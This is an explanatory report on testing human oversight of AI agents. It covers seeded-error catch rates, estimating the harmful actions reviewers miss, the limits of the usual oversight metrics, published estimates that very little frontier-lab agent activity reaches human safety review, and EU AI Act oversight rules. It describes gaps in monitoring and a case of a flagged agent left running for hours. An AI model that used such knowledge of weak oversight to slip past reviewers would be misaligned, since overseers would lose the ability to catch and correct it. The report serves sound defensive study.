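Seeded errors make harmful cases more common, which weakens the prevalence effect and makes people more willing to object. How much this distorts the test depends on where the organisation plants the errors. In the stricter screen's queue, 23% of cases are already harmful, and three seeded errors raise this only to 25%. Among 130 actions that the screen passed, however, about 0.1% would be harmful, and three seeded errors would raise this to more than 2%.

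If an organisation plants errors only during an annual audit, the result may reflect alertness that disappears when the audit ends. The organisation can reduce this problem by planting errors at a steady rate all year, so that reviewers are tested under their ordinary working conditions.

Artificial faults can also be easier to catch than real ones. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* reports that screeners who rated a representative sample of airports' fake threat images judged that 24% showed visible artifacts and 26% were unrealistic. A reviewer might similarly recognise a planted command by a made-up file name or a request unrelated to the rest of the run. If a reviewer recognises a quarter of the seeded errors as fakes and catches all of those, but catches only 60% of the rest, they would score 70%. To check for this, the organisation can mix seeded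 errors with records of real incidents and ask a colleague to pick out the fakes. If the colleague does much better than chance, the fakes need to be more realistic.

A more serious mistake is to test only the cases that reach the reviewer. Suppose the organisation plants 100 errors among all the agents' actions, before the screen. The stricter screen flags 75 of them, and the reviewer stops 60 of those. The end-to-end catch rate is 60%, with a 95% interval of 50% to 69%. If the organisation had planted errors only in the reviewer's queue, it would have reported a catch rate of 80%, because that test leaves out the errors the screen misses.

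Most of an end-to-end test needs no human attention. An organisation can run thousands of seeded errors through the screen, show the reviewer a sample of those it flags, and multiply the screen's hit rate by the reviewer's to estimate the share of errors caught overall. The sample must be drawn from flagged errors because those may also be easier for people to catch. Any flagged error that the reviewer doesn't reach in time counts as a miss.

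### Looking for errors that nobody planted

Seeded errors test only the kinds of failure that somebody thought to include. To find others, a second person can check a random sample of the actions that the screen passed. Harm is so rare among these actions that even 400 checks that found no harm could not rule out a rate of about 0.75%, which would mean 74 harmful actions a day when the true number is ten. The sample is more useful for discovering what kinds of failure get through than for estimating how many do, particularly if it includes extra actions that scored just below the screen's threshold.

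Harmful cases are much more common among those that the first reviewer approved than among the actions that the screen passed. If that reviewer refuses 10% of harmless cases, they approve about 96 cases a day, six of which are harmful. That is one in 16, compared with one in 987 for the screen. The sample should also include some refused cases, because the second reviewer should not know what the first decided.

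When two people review the same cases independently, their overlap gives an estimate of what both missed. Suppose Ann finds 24 harmful actions, Ben finds 20, and 16 appear on both lists. Ann has caught 16 of Ben's 20, or 80%. If she caught 80% of all the harmful actions, her 24 imply a total of 30:

estimated total = (found by Ann × found by Ben) / found by both = (24 × 20) / 16 = 30

Together they found 28 different actions, so there are probably two that neither found. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations by counting how many marked animals turn up in a second catch.

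The method badly underestimates the total when both reviewers find the same errors easy to spot. Suppose there are 300 harmful actions, of which 200 are obvious and 100 subtle. Each reviewer catches all the obvious ones and, independently, 20% of the subtle ones. Each finds 220, and on average 204 are on both lists. The formula gives a total of about 237, and the two reviewers have found 236 between them, so they appear to have missed one when they have actually missed 64. An organisation should therefore treat the estimate as a minimum, and choose second reviewers with different expertise where it can.

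Double review takes twice as much time, so a small team may only have time for a sample of ten cases a day. Double review is also unlikely to uncover harm that comes from a combination of runs, or harm that neither reviewer knows enough to recognise.

Tracing real incidents back through the system can fill some of these gaps. For each incident, an investigator should establish whether the screen flagged the action, whether a person opened the case, what the display showed them and when any refusal took effect. If the screen passed the action, the screen needs improvement, but if a reviewer approved it after seeing clear evidence, reviewers may need a lighter workload. To support these investigations, the organisation must keep each case file exactly as the reviewer saw it. Investigators cannot calculate a catch rate from incidents, because some harm is never discovered, but incidents are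 a good source of new seeded errors.

### What the usual measures can prove

Most organisations already collect some figures about their reviewers, but none of these can replace a catch rate, because they don't include the number of errors there were to catch. The table ranks five of them by how strong a claim each can support.

| Measure | What it can prove | What to change when it slips |
|---|---|---|
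| Queue age | Some reviews came too late to prevent harm | Slow the agents, escalate fewer cases or add reviewers |
| Overrides that someone later confirmed | The reviewer caught at least these errors | If seeded errors also show a fall, look at workload, incentives and case files |
| Review time | Nobody could have read some cases properly | Reduce the workload and have someone else check the fastest approvals |
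| Approval rate | Roughly how often the reviewer refuses harmless actions, when harm is rare | Nothing on this evidence alone; run a seeded test |
| Confidence | How sure reviewers feel | Show reviewers their results on seeded errors |

Queue age comes first because it is simple to interpret. If an action takes effect in ten minutes and its case waits an hour for review, even a skilled reviewer can't prevent the harm. Queue age is also an early sign of a failure that Reid and colleagues list for systems with many agents, in which oversight saturates faster than people can intervene.

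A confirmed override proves that a reviewer caught something, but a fall in overrides could mean that the agents have improved. Review time is informative mainly when it is very short. A reviewer who approves a long case after two seconds has not read it, but one who takes ten minutes might have spent some of them on a phone call. A minimum review time would make the figure look better without making anyone read more. Reviewers' confidence ranks last because, as *Looks Fine to Me* found, people often feel sure of their work even when they have missed a defect.

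Managers also have to decide what to do when the catch rate falls. If the screen is flagging fewer seeded errors, retraining the reviewer will not help. If the reviewer catches fewer only late in a session, shorter sessions are worth trying. If the rate falls for only one kind of fault, such as database permissions, the reviewer may need training, or someone else may need to take those cases. Linking pay to the catch rate would be risky because it would reward reviewers for learning to recognise seeded errors.

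### How much agent activity reaches a person

These tests are especially important at the companies that develop the most advanced AI, because they run agents on such a large scale. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues estimate in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a November 2026 report from the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, that less than 0.01% of agent activity inside these companies reaches dedicated human safety review. They infer that OpenAI escalated between 0.001% and 0.01% of its internal coding runs.

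They estimate that people review an even smaller share of transcripts at Anthropic. The company's automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, or one or two in every thousand, which implies a weekly total of 50 to 100 million. People review about 50 transcripts a week, or one in every one to two million.

The arithmetic is correct, but the figures it combines may not cover the same activity. The flag count and its rate come from one Anthropic publication and cover only the company's most-used internal platform, while the 50 reviews come from another publication. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on that second publication, describes the reviews as coming from a monitor that at some point receives roughly half of the text from agents' software. Even if the resulting share were ten times too low, people would still review no more than one transcript in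 100,000, so the general claim of less than 0.01% would still be correct.

The report's summary leaves out an important qualification, "dedicated", when it says that people review less than 0.01% of agent activity. The estimate does not count the checking that engineers do as part of their jobs. A tiny share also doesn't prove that the review is bad. If 20 of Anthropic's 100,000 weekly flags were serious and the filters worked perfectly, reviewers would see all 20 among their 50 cases, but if 1,000 were serious, they could see at most 5% of them. The published figures are not enough to tell these situations apart.

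Pistillo and colleagues therefore propose planting flaws, such as a code change with a hidden way in for attackers, across all agent activity and measuring the share that gets past both the automated monitors and the people. In the running case, the end-to-end catch rate is 60%, so this share would be 40%. They cite as precedents airport screening and American clinical laboratories, which must process samples whose correct results the tester knows but the laboratory does not. For major decisions that companies reserve for people, such as releasing a model, they propose planting flawed recommendations and counting how many the decision-makers reject.

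Apollo has run such tests on automated checks at Anthropic and OpenAI. Pistillo and colleagues say that nobody has published a comparable test of the human reviewers behind the companies' monitors. Anthropic's experiment with hired testers covered people answering approval prompts, not the company's safety reviewers. Anthropic acknowledges that it did not extensively evaluate its human review step, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for reviewers as future work.

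The proposal would need common rules before anyone could compare companies. A company that chose its own flaws could score well by planting obvious ones, so an outside body should choose them or at least grade their difficulty. Pistillo and colleagues recommend independent examination of what companies report. They also warn that the tests would probably overstate how well reviewers catch flaws in ordinary work, because people behave differently when they suspect a test.

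They also propose measuring the time from an agent's action to a flag, from the flag to a human review, and from the review to a remedy. In one OpenAI incident that would count as a success by catch rate alone, the monitor flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person started reviewing the case three minutes later, but the run continued for another 2.5 hours before someone stopped it.

Pistillo and colleagues also argue that a surge of 5,000 flags could take years to clear at 50 reviews a week, which works out to 100 weeks, or just under two years. However, 50 is the number of cases that Anthropic's filters pass to people each week, not a measured limit on how many those people could review in an emergency. A drill with a large batch of seeded errors would show how fast they can work and how many errors they miss at that speed.

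### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems, including many used in hiring, education, credit scoring and medicine. An agent that edits a company's code is not covered merely because it is an agent. The amended text (European Commission, *Article 14*) requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, with measures that match the level of risk.

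As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output, and remain aware that they may rely on it too much. They must also be able to disregard or reverse its output and stop the system safely.

Article 14 doesn't require a measured catch rate or mention seeded errors. Its most specific rule is that when a system identifies someone remotely by their face or other physical features, at least two competent people must separately confirm the identification before anyone acts on it. There are exceptions in areas such as law enforcement and border control. This is a form of double review, but the law sets no minimum accuracy for the two reviewers.

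These requirements do not apply yet. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, they apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. EU legislators postponed both dates in 2026, partly because the technical standards were late.

Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, contrast two ways of checking compliance. An auditor could use a checklist of items such as whether a stop button exists and whether staff have received training. This is cheap, but an organisation could tick every item and still have reviewers who miss most errors. Or the auditor could watch overseers at work and test whether they detect faulty outputs and override them correctly. This provides real evidence,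 but it needs expertise, and the results may not apply in another workplace or after the next software update. Langer and colleagues suggest using empirical tests where a checklist does not give a clear answer.

The effort of testing is a weaker objection for AI agents than for many other systems, because the organisation already has a queue of recorded actions into which it can insert faults. In the running example, a continuous test takes nine minutes of a reviewer's day. Setting it up and checking the results would take longer, but a company that runs thousands of actions a day can probably spare the time.

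A European standard on human oversight may eventually make the legal duty more precise. *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German edition of the draft, has clauses on overloaded overseers and on testing for automation bias. DIN, the German standards body, published it in August and accepted comments until 7 October. If the EU adopts the final version as a harmonised standard, providers that follow it will be presumed to comply with the requirements it covers.
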